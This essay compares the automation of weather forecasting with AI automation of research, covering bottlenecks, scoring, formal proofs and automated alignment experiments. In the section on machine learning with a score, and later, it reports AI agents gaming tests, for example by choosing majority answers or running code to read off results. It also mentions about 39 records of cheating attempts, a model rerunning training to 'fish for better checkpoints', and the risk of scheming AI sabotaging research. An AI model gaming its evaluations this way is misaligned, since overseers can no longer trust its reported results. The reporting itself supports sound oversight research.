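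People at Anthropic had noticed this by 2025. One employee estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of their questions now went to Claude. A senior engineer regretted that junior staff came to him less often, but thought they were getting better answers and learning faster. Another said they could judge Claude's work because they had learned programming "the hard way", and that a beginner would need deliberate effort to do the same. Anthropic calls the problem a "paradox of supervision", because people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose them by relying on it.

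Beginners also hand over work to AI more readily than their seniors. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists, of whom 20 per cent regularly used agents that write and run analysis code. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers did so, more than twice the proportion of tenured professors. The survey recruited people by offering free access to Claude, so these rates are probably too high for social science as a whole. They still suggest that the people with the least practice in analysis are now getting the least of it. The survey doesn't show whether this harms them. A fair test would plant errors in AI-written analyses and compare how well researchers trained before and after coding agents arrived could find them at the same career stage. If the newer group did as well, the worry about training would be mistaken.

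### Research may stall at its human steps

All five predictions assume that people can add to the machine's work but aren't required for it. That was true of forecasting, since the Albany office could send out MOS at four in the morning without anyone looking at it. A research project, however, may be unable to continue until a person chooses the experiment, checks the analysis or approves the next step. Researchers would then still be necessary, even if they did very little of the work.

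Suppose a project takes 100 working days, and AI systems learn to do 90 of them ten times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 9, but the other 10 still need people, so the project takes 19 days. In general, if people's steps take up a share h of the original time and the AI's part becomes s times faster:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If people still do a tenth of the original work (h = 0.1) and AI does the rest ten times faster (s = 10), the whole project runs 5.3 times faster, and the human part takes up 53 per cent of the shortened project's time. Even infinitely fast AI could not make the project more than ten times faster, a limit that computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

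There are signs of such delays. Google and MIT FutureTech, a research group, surveyed 637 American and British researchers, who said AI saved them about seven hours a week, yet nearly half had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*). In the social-science survey, people who used coding agents had posted about 75 per cent more working papers than others in the same discipline and career stage, but had not submitted more papers to journals. That may reflect a bottleneck in finishing papers, but it may also be too early to tell, because the agents were new and early adopters may already have been more productive.

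The strongest reply is that the better AI becomes at the rest of the work, the more a laboratory gains by automating the human part or by no longer requiring a person to do it. In the 19-day project, doubling the speed of the AI's part again would save 4.5 days, and doubling the speed of the human part would save 5. If the AI's part were already a hundred times faster than the original, doubling its speed would save less than half a day, while doubling the speed of the human part would still save 5 days.

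Researchers can also move their own time to the slow steps. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses this to test whether human steps limit research at Anthropic, though some METR colleagues disagree with the analysis. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as before. Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work to be useful, even instant coding would only let the researcher do twice as much of that other work, so useful code could at most double. The eightfold increase therefore seems to rule out such a strict bottleneck, unless at least three quarters of the new code was padding or served no purpose.

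Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the real gain, and Kwa lists code that people would never have bothered to write by hand. Assuming that extra code helps by less and less, Kwa calculates that eight times the code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive. The central estimate is about 2.5 after allowing for code of uneven value. The gap between 8 and 2.5 measures how much the other steps hold research back without stopping it. Computing power limits research further, because experiments need computers as well as people. On one estimate that Kwa cites, making researchers 2.8 times as productive would make the company's research as a whole only 1.8 times as fast.

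Laboratories have also begun to automate the slow steps. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as quickly as Claude writes it. An automated reviewer already checks every proposed change, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at the company over the next year.

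But a strong motive to automate a step does not make automating it possible. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects engineering to hold research back less and less, and good ideas to become more valuable than good execution. Anthropic answers that most progress in AI comes from small improvements, which Claude is good at, and that "research taste" may be another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire. If Lambert is right, researchers with good ideas will matter more as the rest of the work gets easier, whereas forecasters who edited temperatures never became more important in this way.

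Some steps need a person only because an institution requires approval, and better AI does not remove that requirement. A laboratory would have to drop it, as Australia's weather bureau did when it stopped expecting forecasters to revise every temperature. The bureau had years of scores to justify that decision. A laboratory without such scores would save just as much time if it stopped reviewing its AI's work, but it would not know how many errors it was missing.

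## Whether research results can be checked as forecasts are

Australia's weather bureau had to develop a way to score forecasts before it could stop expecting forecasters to revise every temperature. The work began as a research project in 2015, and the system became fully operational only in 2022. A laboratory that wants such evidence about its researchers would have to do similar work, usually with far fewer results to score and less agreement about what counts as a good one.

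### Evidence Targeted Automation

The Australian system includes a set of web pages called "Evidence Targeted Automation". Staff choose a region and compare the official forecasts with fully automated ones over several months, for each number of days ahead. Loveday and colleagues designed the pages to help the bureau decide which forecasts to automate, and included explanations of the charts for managers who are not experts in verification.

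Because of the scores, the Northern Territory's forecasters stopped making most of their harmful edits to temperatures. For high mountain peaks, the scores showed that forecasters' wind forecasts were better but not why, so the bureau's scientists had to interview the forecasters before automating their method. A laboratory could try to automate the method of a researcher who is unusually good at spotting bad data in the same way, if it had scores to identify that researcher and the researcher could explain the method.

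Even for wind speed, which instruments record every minute, the bureau could not fairly compare automated forecasts with forecasters' for years, because nobody had settled what the forecast meant. The automated system predicted a middle value for the sustained wind at a given moment. Forecasters aimed closer to the strongest sustained wind during the hour, which was more useful for wind warnings and some fire danger products. If the wind is 20 km/h at three o'clock and peaks at 28 km/h twenty minutes later, a computer forecast of 20 and a forecaster's 28 are both correct by their own definitions, but a score based on the three o'clock reading would give the forecaster an error of 8 km/h.

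After the scores revealed the confusion, the bureau defined two separate forecasts. Its scientists then used past observations to fit a simple equation that estimated the hour's peak wind from the wind on the hour. When they tested the equation on forecasts for the spring of 2019, it predicted the peak better than both the official forecasts and the old automated ones at every forecast range. Some of the apparent difference in skill had come from comparing forecasts of different quantities.

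The bureau also had to decide which observations to use. Forecasters told the developers they would trust scores based on weather stations more than scores based on maps that estimate conditions between stations. The maps had known faults, and the rainfall maps did not cover the same 24 hours as the forecasts. Loveday and colleagues chose the stations, but left out those that did not represent their surroundings, such as one on the edge of an exposed cliff. Just and Foley describe a similar dispute in the United States, where the weather service treats a blended map as the truth and some forecasters object that it dampens the readings from airport stations. Their objection is reasonable, but airports are more open than the places where most people live.

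A weather service can settle such questions once and use the answers for years, but researchers often have to settle them again for each project and may not know what would count as an answer until they are well into the work.

### How many cases a fair comparison needs

Suppose forecasters' edits reduce the average temperature error by 0.15°F. On any one forecast the edit may help or hurt by much more than that, so let the difference between the edited and unedited errors have a standard deviation of 2°F. The uncertainty in the average difference is then 2 divided by the square root of the number of cases, n. For a gain of 0.15°F to stand out from chance at the usual 95 per cent level, it has to be at least 1.96 times that uncertainty, which gives:

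n = (1.96 × 2 / 0.15)² ≈ 680

Even with 680 independent cases, the weather service would detect a true gain of this size only about half the time, because the sample average is as likely to fall below 0.15°F as above it. Raising the chance of detection to 80 per cent would take about 1,400 independent cases. Neighbouring cities and successive days share the same weather, so their forecasts are not fully independent and the service would need more of them. But an office that forecasts a high and a low for five cities produces 3,650 comparisons a year, and it can continue collecting them until it has enough.

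A laboratory that finishes 20 similar projects a year would need 34 years to reach 680, and would replace its AI system many times in that period. After one year, it could detect only a gain about six times as large relative to the spread of its results. It could therefore learn fairly quickly whether its researchers make an enormous difference to projects, but not whether they make a modest one. Smaller pieces of work are easier to compare because there are more of them. A software team, for example, may make thousands of changes a year. Scores will therefore accumulate fastest for coding and slowest for the choice of what to study.

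### Proofs that a computer can check

Research also varies in how clearly a single result can be judged. Carlsmith calls the easiest kind to judge "number-go-up" research, where the evaluator mainly checks whether a measurement improved. In what he calls normal science, the evaluator asks whether a hypothesis fits the data or whether an experiment produced something interesting. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, people have to rely mostly on thinking about the answer, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement that way. Carlsmith puts mathematics with normal science because its methods of checking are strong. But when a computer checks every step of a proof, the result is easier to check than a weather forecast, because a single case is enough to show whether the proof is correct.

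The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how quickly a research result can be checked. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. The maintainers of Lean and its formal mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for the certification. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

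*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of these programs checked the whole proof in less than half an hour. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the checks with Claude Code, so Claude helped to check a proof that it had helped to find. That matters little here, because the result comes from the checking programs, which other people also ran.

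The first of the four grounds still depends on human judgement, much as the Australian wind scores depended on a definition. If the formal statement had been slightly wrong, the computer would have verified a proof of the wrong theorem. Experts had examined the statement of the Riemann hypothesis carefully because it is so famous, but they would not yet have examined a theorem that an AI system had just invented.

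The check also does not establish how much Alpöge contributed. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account at length. He writes that he had noticed two quite different ideas working together in a simplified problem, and that he guided Claude to the right setting for combining them on the real one. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He thought fellow mathematicians would "fall out of their chairs" at one of its suggestions, about how long a chain of transformations the argument needed.

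Other people divide the credit differently. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone and that Alpöge's guidance over several months was essential. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) is unsure how much of Alpöge's success reflects skill in directing AI and how much reflects better models and more computing power, but suspects some of both. The result is as certain as any in science, but how much Alpöge contributed is still a matter of opinion. To find out, Anthropic would have to give the same model the same problem and computing power without Alpöge, and nobody seems to have published such a test.

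The checking programs also don't measure whether anyone understands the proof. Harrison Dupré reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026) that Alpöge released it without a formal written paper and said it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Persiflage tells students that the goal of mathematics is understanding, not being first to prove something. A mathematics department that counted only certified theorems would give no credit for the remaining work of explaining their proofs.

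### Machine learning with a score

Researchers in much of machine learning try to improve a numerical score, although the score may be a poor measure of what they want. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which a weaker AI model taught a stronger one. The experiment is a small-scale version of a problem people may face when supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A training method scored 0 if the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it could have with ideal training.

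Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, proposing ideas, testing them and sharing the results, and reached 0.97. The best method also did well on mathematics problems new to the agents (0.94) and moderately well on coding (0.47). But when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic thinks this may reflect the limits of an early trial that tested only one idea. It also says that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

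A temperature score does not have this weakness, because it measures how well a forecast predicts something the public wants to know, such as tomorrow's high in Albany. The strong model's score on test questions mattered only as a sign that the method might work elsewhere.

A weather model also cannot tamper with the thermometer, whereas some of Claude's agents found ways around the test. One noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignore the teacher. Another was supposed to predict whether pieces of code worked, but it ran them and read off the results. Anthropic caught and disqualified these cases, and says people will need to inspect automated researchers' methods as well as their results.

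In an August follow-up, Anthropic asked Claude to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, including deception and flattery, with public tests to measure progress. Claude's methods for deception closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on average, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20 per cent. Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison because the conditions favoured Claude. It made more than 150 attempts in one run and saw a score after each, while the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their proposals after seeing how they scored.

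This time the methods also worked on tests that Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 also closed 65 per cent of the gap in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger commercial model. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, had closed 72 per cent. The failure in April therefore did not reflect a general limit on automated research.

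Anthropic is more cautious about the tests themselves. Some kinds of misbehaviour are so rare or so new that no test exists for them, and the experiment did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 records of the agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 39, though it could count only the cheating it recognized. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that Claude caught most of the cheating, because bad intentions still tend to appear in a model's written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

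### Experiments that need interpretation

Many research questions have no numerical score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on two such questions, each taken from an unpublished paper so that the agent could not find the answer online. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's incoming data no longer resemble its training data. The researchers who wrote each paper, who had spent months on its question, graded the agent's work as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

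Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. They did all the engineering except for one software fault that people had to fix. The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own. But the agents abandoned them after small tests, mostly on artificial or hand-picked data, and then presented the failures as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on changing data, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded from this that none could work. The sample-size problem applies here too, because a test with too few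 cases will often miss a real effect.

The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the authors later made, and over about fifteen rounds the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. One lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that recommendation too much weight. They responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a new approach, although each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

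Because both papers were bad, a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally perceptive, so Kirgis and colleagues do not conclude that AI is already better at judging research than at doing it. Their test also has limits. It covered only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The team discloses that some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They repeated one of the two projects with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures. But they could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research, so the results describe what most outsiders could use in mid-2026.

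### When human judges disagree

NeurIPS has also tested its human reviewers. In 2014 and 2021, the conference's chairs sent about a tenth of the submissions to two committees that did not know each other's decisions. In 2014 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers (Cortes and Lawrence, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). In 2021 they disagreed about 203 of 882, or 23 per cent (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). If they had accepted the same proportion of papers at random, they would have disagreed about 35 per cent.

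In both years, a paper that one committee accepted had only about an even chance of being accepted by the other. Some of these papers were borderline. If close calls count as agreement, the disagreement in 2021 falls to 16 per cent. Reviewers agreed least about which papers were best. One set of committees chose 29 papers for special prominence and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

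Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after adjusting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variance in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. This makes the laboratory's sample-size problem worse, because the number of cases needed rises in proportion to the variance. To compare two groups of projects using one such reviewer per project, the laboratory would need about twice as many projects as with a perfect judge.

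Cortes and Lawrence also counted citations of the 2014 papers over the following seven years. Reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers, but rejected papers that appeared elsewhere tended to attract more citations if they had scored higher. Accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to find, and citations are only a rough measure of worth. Still, Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at recognizing poor papers but bad at recognizing good ones. That makes the two rejections in Kirgis and colleagues' test more trustworthy than two acceptances would have been.

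Using one AI reviewer for everything could make a laboratory's judgements more consistent without making them more accurate. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and both be wrong. When human reviewers make different mistakes, one committee may accept a good paper that another rejected, but an AI reviewer with a fixed bias would reject the same kind of good paper every time.

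### Judgement without feedback

If scores are scarce, laboratories may have to rely on experienced researchers' sense of what is promising. Psychologists have studied how far to trust such intuition in other professions. Daniel Kahneman came from a tradition that emphasized the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein from one that admired the intuition of skilled people at work. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed on when to trust it. The expert's environment must be predictable enough to contain patterns, and the expert must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The environment can still be uncertain. Poker players, for example, can learn which moves are good even though a good move only improves the odds.

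Weather forecasting can meet these conditions, provided that forecasters see their scores. Programming often does too, because a test may fail within seconds. A scientist may wait years to learn whether a research question was a good choice, and a reviewer who turns down a good paper may never learn of the mistake. People can therefore spend twenty years in either role and gain confidence without much skill.

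The people who worked with Kirgis and colleagues had trouble predicting where the agents would fail. Before seeing any results, nine of eleven expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve, but the engineering went smoothly. They were better at predicting problems with the agents' judgement, as ten of twelve expected shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not take. If they had been supervising the agents, they might have spent much of their time checking the engineering, which needed it least.

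### Whether weak checks protect researchers

Researchers could remain necessary for longer than forecasters did because research lacks clear scores. AI systems, like MOS, learn best from answers that someone can check. Where no one can check the answers, somebody has to decide which results to believe. Anthropic expects that evaluating experiments could become the main bottleneck in AI safety research, because AI systems can produce ideas so easily. On this view, researchers' contribution will shrink less than forecasters' did.

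Carlsmith gives reasons why this protection may not last. Evaluators can predict how an AI system will behave on tasks they cannot check by studying how it behaves on tasks they can. AI systems can also do large amounts of checkable research on better methods of evaluation. Businesses will face the same difficulty whenever they automate work that is hard to judge, so many will pay to solve it.

Predicting from checkable work to uncheckable work is risky, though. In Australia, average temperature scores hid the forecasters' advantage in extreme heat, even though thermometer readings were available for both ordinary and extremely hot days. Carlsmith also warns that a scheming AI system, meaning one that secretly pursues aims of its own, might sabotage its research or withhold its best work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers a plan for handing over AI safety research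 that starts with building agents that can run experiments and confirming that they are not scheming. If that confirmation is wrong, good results on checkable tasks are little reason to trust the agents with anything else.

A laboratory may also stop using human judgement without any evidence that it can do so safely. Suppose researchers' reviews prevent one seriously mistaken conclusion in every 50 projects, and the laboratory finishes 20 projects a year. If it drops the reviews, it has about a two-in-three chance of finishing the first year without such a mistake, in which case managers would see faster work and no harm. Even if a mistake did get through, in conceptual research it might go unrecognized for years.

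The opposite error, keeping human judgement that makes results worse, is just as easy to miss. The Northern Territory's forecasters missed it even though they could check their forecasts against measured temperatures. Senior scientists who override an AI system's proposals could make results worse for much longer before anyone noticed, and their seniority would make the overrides look justified.

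Which error a laboratory makes will probably depend on who has to prove their case. Australia's forecasters were already editing every forecast, so managers who wanted less editing had reason to collect evidence. At an AI company in a hurry, the delay from human review is obvious, so the people who want to keep the review may have to show how much it helps. With 20 projects a year, they could not show this even if it helped a good deal. In a hospital or a university, where rules may require a named person to approve the work, the same lack of evidence would tend to keep human review in place.

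Carlsmith describes a way to avoid the delay, in which automated research continues while people evaluate it and step in only when they find a problem. Australian forecasters work similarly when they start from an automated draft. But they can check the next day whether stepping in helped, which supervisors of conceptual research cannot do.

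## Whether research has a stable target as the atmosphere is

Unlike a weather service, a laboratory would face changing questions even if it could score every result. An NWS office forecasts tomorrow's high in Albany year after year, whereas a laboratory that solves a problem moves on to another. People who call the atmosphere a stable target may mean that the question stays the same, that the laws of physics do, or that chaos limits how accurate any forecast can be. Research also has fixed laws, but it has no known limit of this kind, and researchers choose their own questions.

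### Fixed laws and changing models

Model output statistics (MOS) relies on the atmosphere over Albany behaving much as it did before, and on the forecast model's errors staying much the same. The atmosphere has been the more stable of the two. When modellers upgrade the model, its errors change, but the MOS equations still correct for the old ones.

In the invented example for Albany, the old model gave 50°F on an overcast day, and the MOS equation lowered this to 45°F, which was about right. Suppose an upgrade fixes the model's error, so that the model itself gives 45°F. The equation still corrects for cloud and returns 40.5°F, so the forecast is worse than it was before the upgrade.

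The American MOS had this kind of trouble after the model changes of 2010 and 2011 that Huntemann and colleagues describe. Its outdated equations may partly explain why forecasters predicted the chance of rain better than it did from 2012 to 2014.

AI systems change more often than weather models, and nobody waits years to collect a record of their errors. A researcher may learn that one system mishandles missing data, then find that the next version handles it correctly but makes a different mistake. With each release, people have new mistakes to catch, and some of what they had learned no longer applies.

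### Weather outside the record

The weather can also go beyond anything in a model's data. This ought to be hardest for AI weather models, which have no physical equations. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested two such models on heat over the world's land in 2022. They counted a record whenever the temperature at a point on their map exceeded the highest value for that place, month and hour between 1979 and 2017.

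Every run in the main European ensemble, which uses physics, was too cool for 39 to 45 per cent of the records, depending on how far ahead the forecast was. For the AI ensembles, the figure was 9 to 21 per cent. Three days ahead, their Brier scores for the chance of a record were 21 and 24 per cent better than the European ensemble's. For London on 19 July 2022, every European run was too cool both 36 and 12 hours ahead, while one of the AI ensembles still gave a substantial chance of temperatures near the actual one.

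After Wessel and colleagues statistically corrected the European ensemble for its past errors, it missed about as few records as the AI models. But it then overpredicted records, which occurred only 72 per cent as often as its probabilities implied.

Zhang and others reached the opposite conclusion earlier in 2026, finding that AI models underestimate record heat more than physics-based models do. Wessel and colleagues object that this comparison relied mostly on single forecasts of different kinds. Developers usually train a single-forecast AI model to minimize squared error, so it learns to predict an average. If 35°C and a record 41°C are equally likely, the model will predict 38°C and never forecast the record. A single run of a physics-based model produces one possible outcome, which will sometimes be 41°C. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme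 Events* (2026) avoids this problem by estimating each model's potential accuracy, meaning its accuracy after ideal statistical correction. On record-breaking events, the AI model GraphCast beat the leading European physics model for every variable, type of record and range.

The result depends partly on which dataset defines a record. Two standard reconstructions of the weather of 2022 contain about 623,000 and 796,000 records, but only 317,000 appear in both. The AI models lost much of their lead when tested against the reconstruction that developers had not used to fine-tune them, and at some hours the European ensemble predicted records better. When tested against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models were ahead again, by 7 to 19 per cent. Wessel and colleagues studied only one year and one variable, and they do not rule out that AI models extrapolate badly. Record heat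 in London may also be ordinary in Madrid, so a model could have learned how such heat behaves from other places.

Australian forecasters did better than the guidance in extreme heat, but that guidance predated these models, and better guidance may now remove some of their advantage. The lesson for researchers is that a machine can handle a case outside the historical record if it follows the same rules as the cases inside it.

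### The ceiling on forecasts

No forecaster or model can be accurate indefinitely far ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the usual two-week limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early global model doubled every five days. That doubling rate alone would not set a limit, because if it held for every error, halving the error in the starting state would always gain another five days, and better instruments could extend forecasts forever.

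Edward Lorenz explained in 1969 why better measurements cannot extend weather forecasts indefinitely. Errors at small scales, such as a misplaced gust, grow much faster than errors in large weather systems, and they spread to larger scales. Each halving of the starting error therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving added five days, the second two and a half, and so on, the total gain could never exceed ten days, however good the instruments became. Estimates from more realistic models have since put the forecasting limit at 15 to 20 days or slightly more, and at about 23 days for ensembles.

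As guidance approaches such a ceiling, anyone has less room to improve on it. Suppose 3°F of the error in a forecast is unavoidable. A perfect forecaster could remove 40 per cent of the guidance's error when it misses by 5°F, but only 14 per cent when it misses by 3.5°F. The accuracy forecasters add would therefore shrink even if they never made an avoidable mistake. This effect matters most for forecasts a week or more ahead, and it probably explains little of the change in forecasters' lead on next-day temperature.

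AI has reopened the question of how far ahead the weather can be forecast. Vonich and Hakim used the known weather of 2020 to adjust the starting states of the AI model GraphCast, so as to make its forecasts match what happened next. Across 732 starting times, this cut the squared error ten days ahead by 86 per cent on average. In a smaller set of 61, which they adjusted using 32 days of later weather, the forecasts remained useful by a common standard for 27.5 days.

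Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting states using later weather, which a real forecaster doesn't have, and they say no method yet exists for finding such states in real time. Some of the adjustment also made up for GraphCast's own faults. When they gave the same starting states to a different AI model, its error four days ahead fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast.

A harder objection is that their version of GraphCast uses a grid too coarse to represent the small-scale processes in Lorenz's argument. They answer that the forecasts followed the real atmosphere, which has those processes, so small errors may affect large weather patterns only weakly. If so, the limit on forecasting is about twice as long as meteorologists believed. For now, the work has challenged the two-week limit but hasn't given weather services a way to forecast beyond it.

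### Whether research has a ceiling

Some research tasks have an obvious ceiling, since nobody can make a correct proof more correct, but others have a ceiling that nobody can locate. In the nanoGPT speedrun, for example, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time, which can never fall to zero. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* distinguishes easy improvements in such work from deep ones, and counts Muon as deep. People devised this training method in 2024, and it cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Contributors credited AI systems with helping in four recent improvements. Charney and Lorenz tried to calculate how many days ahead a forecast could be useful, but no one can calculate how many deep improvements remain.

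Research as a whole has no known limit, because answers tend to lead to further work. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), mathematicians substantially improved on the model's result within weeks.

Near the limit of how far ahead weather can be predicted, the best forecaster and the best model would be almost equally accurate. Research has no such limit, so there will always be something left to discover, but AI systems can also get much further ahead of people than a weather model can. In mathematics, for example, OpenAI released hundreds of results in October 2026 before almost anyone understood the proofs.

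### Who sets the question

Unlike forecasters on shift, researchers choose their questions, and a good question can be a contribution in itself. In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture that, if true, would rule out one class of very large speed-ups from quantum computers. An attempted proof that Aaronson discussed in 2019 turned out to be wrong. AI proved the conjecture in November 2026, as Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). He and Ambainis had contributed the question, and a reason to care about it, 17 years before AI answered it.

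Many of AI's successes in mathematics have followed this pattern. In August 2026 Quanta Magazine traced the greatest of them to problems that Erdős had posed. That month Noam Brown of OpenAI said that its model Astra was not "building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. Brown added that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success, apparently including some of the Millennium problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. One of them is the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved less than four months later. Brown's remark about posing conjectures may hold for longer, but the proof is a reason not to treat a model's present failures as permanent.

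People do not always choose well either. In *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American that belief in the unit distance conjecture had probably limited human progress on it. Experts who expect a statement to be true have little reason to spend years looking for a counterexample.

### Invention with a clear score

AI could be good at choosing research questions but bad at inventing methods to answer them, or the reverse. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of invention in which Epoch AI asked agents to devise a new way to train a language model further after its main training, and to beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI compared their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique, developed by humans, in which a model learns from its own earlier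 mistakes. The two models in the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen SDPO. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and no internet access.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training considerably. With equal training time it achieved 15 per cent, and Sol seems to have done so by copying methods it already knew. Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent according to Owen's full report (2026), and its technique failed to improve performance according to the summary. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which raises the best score by luck alone. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

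These agents could use a number to check whether an idea worked, which most researchers can't do, so the lack of a clear score cannot explain their failure. In Anthropic's experiment with one AI model teaching another, by contrast, nine copies of Claude used a clear score to far outperform two researchers. A clear score lets agents search through ideas quickly, but they can still miss the good one.

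Epoch AI's test does not completely isolate invention. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out during the work, and both had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. They did better than the first two models, and Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. But neither fully solved the task, and Fable 5 fell short of the original result even when Epoch AI gave it the paper. Access to the idea evidently helped, but implementing it was also difficult.

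The human standard was also high, because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked. Most researchers with 3,000 hours of computing would presumably not have found anything as good. A fairer comparison would give several research teams the same task and resources, and count their failures too.

### New constructions in mathematics

Epoch AI published this result in the same week that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had posed in 2002. Imagine a network in which every point needs a colour. Each link has a rule that pairs the colours, so that a colour at one end allows exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, a computer can find it easily by trying each colour at one point and following the links. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes extremely hard as soon as a few rules have to be broken. With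 enough colours, it would be NP-hard even to tell a network where some colouring obeys 99 per cent of the rules from one where none obeys more than 1 per cent. (NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.)

The proof implies that, for many problems of finding the best arrangement, no fast method can do much better than a standard method of approximation. OpenAI released it with a certificate in Lean, so people did not have to follow the argument to check that it was correct. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for as long as Aaronson had known her, found that it contained an entirely new construction.

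That is a change from May, when the unit distance model had applied known tools in an unfamiliar setting. Sébastien Bubeck, who led OpenAI's work in mathematics, told Scientific American that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new and had "just executed like an amazing mathematician". Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that by August an OpenAI model had also shown that non-sofic groups exist. Mathematicians use groups to describe symmetry, and a sofic group is one that finite arrangements can approximate closely. Nobody had known whether every group was sofic until the model constructed one that is not.

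So AI can invent, though not reliably on request. Epoch AI set one task in advance and reported the result. OpenAI could try many open problems and announce only the ones its models solved, which is like scoring a forecaster only on days when the forecast was good. OpenAI's models were also probably stronger, and they couldn't exploit lucky runs because a proof checker was used. These differences could explain most of the contrast between the two results, even if humans have no special gift for invention.

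The Unique Games Conjecture was also about as stable a target as research offers. Its wording had stayed the same for 24 years, and a large literature explained what a proof would have to do. The proof is strong evidence against the idea that AI can only recombine old methods, but since Khot had already posed the question, it is no evidence that AI would have thought to ask it.

### Whether moving on protects researchers

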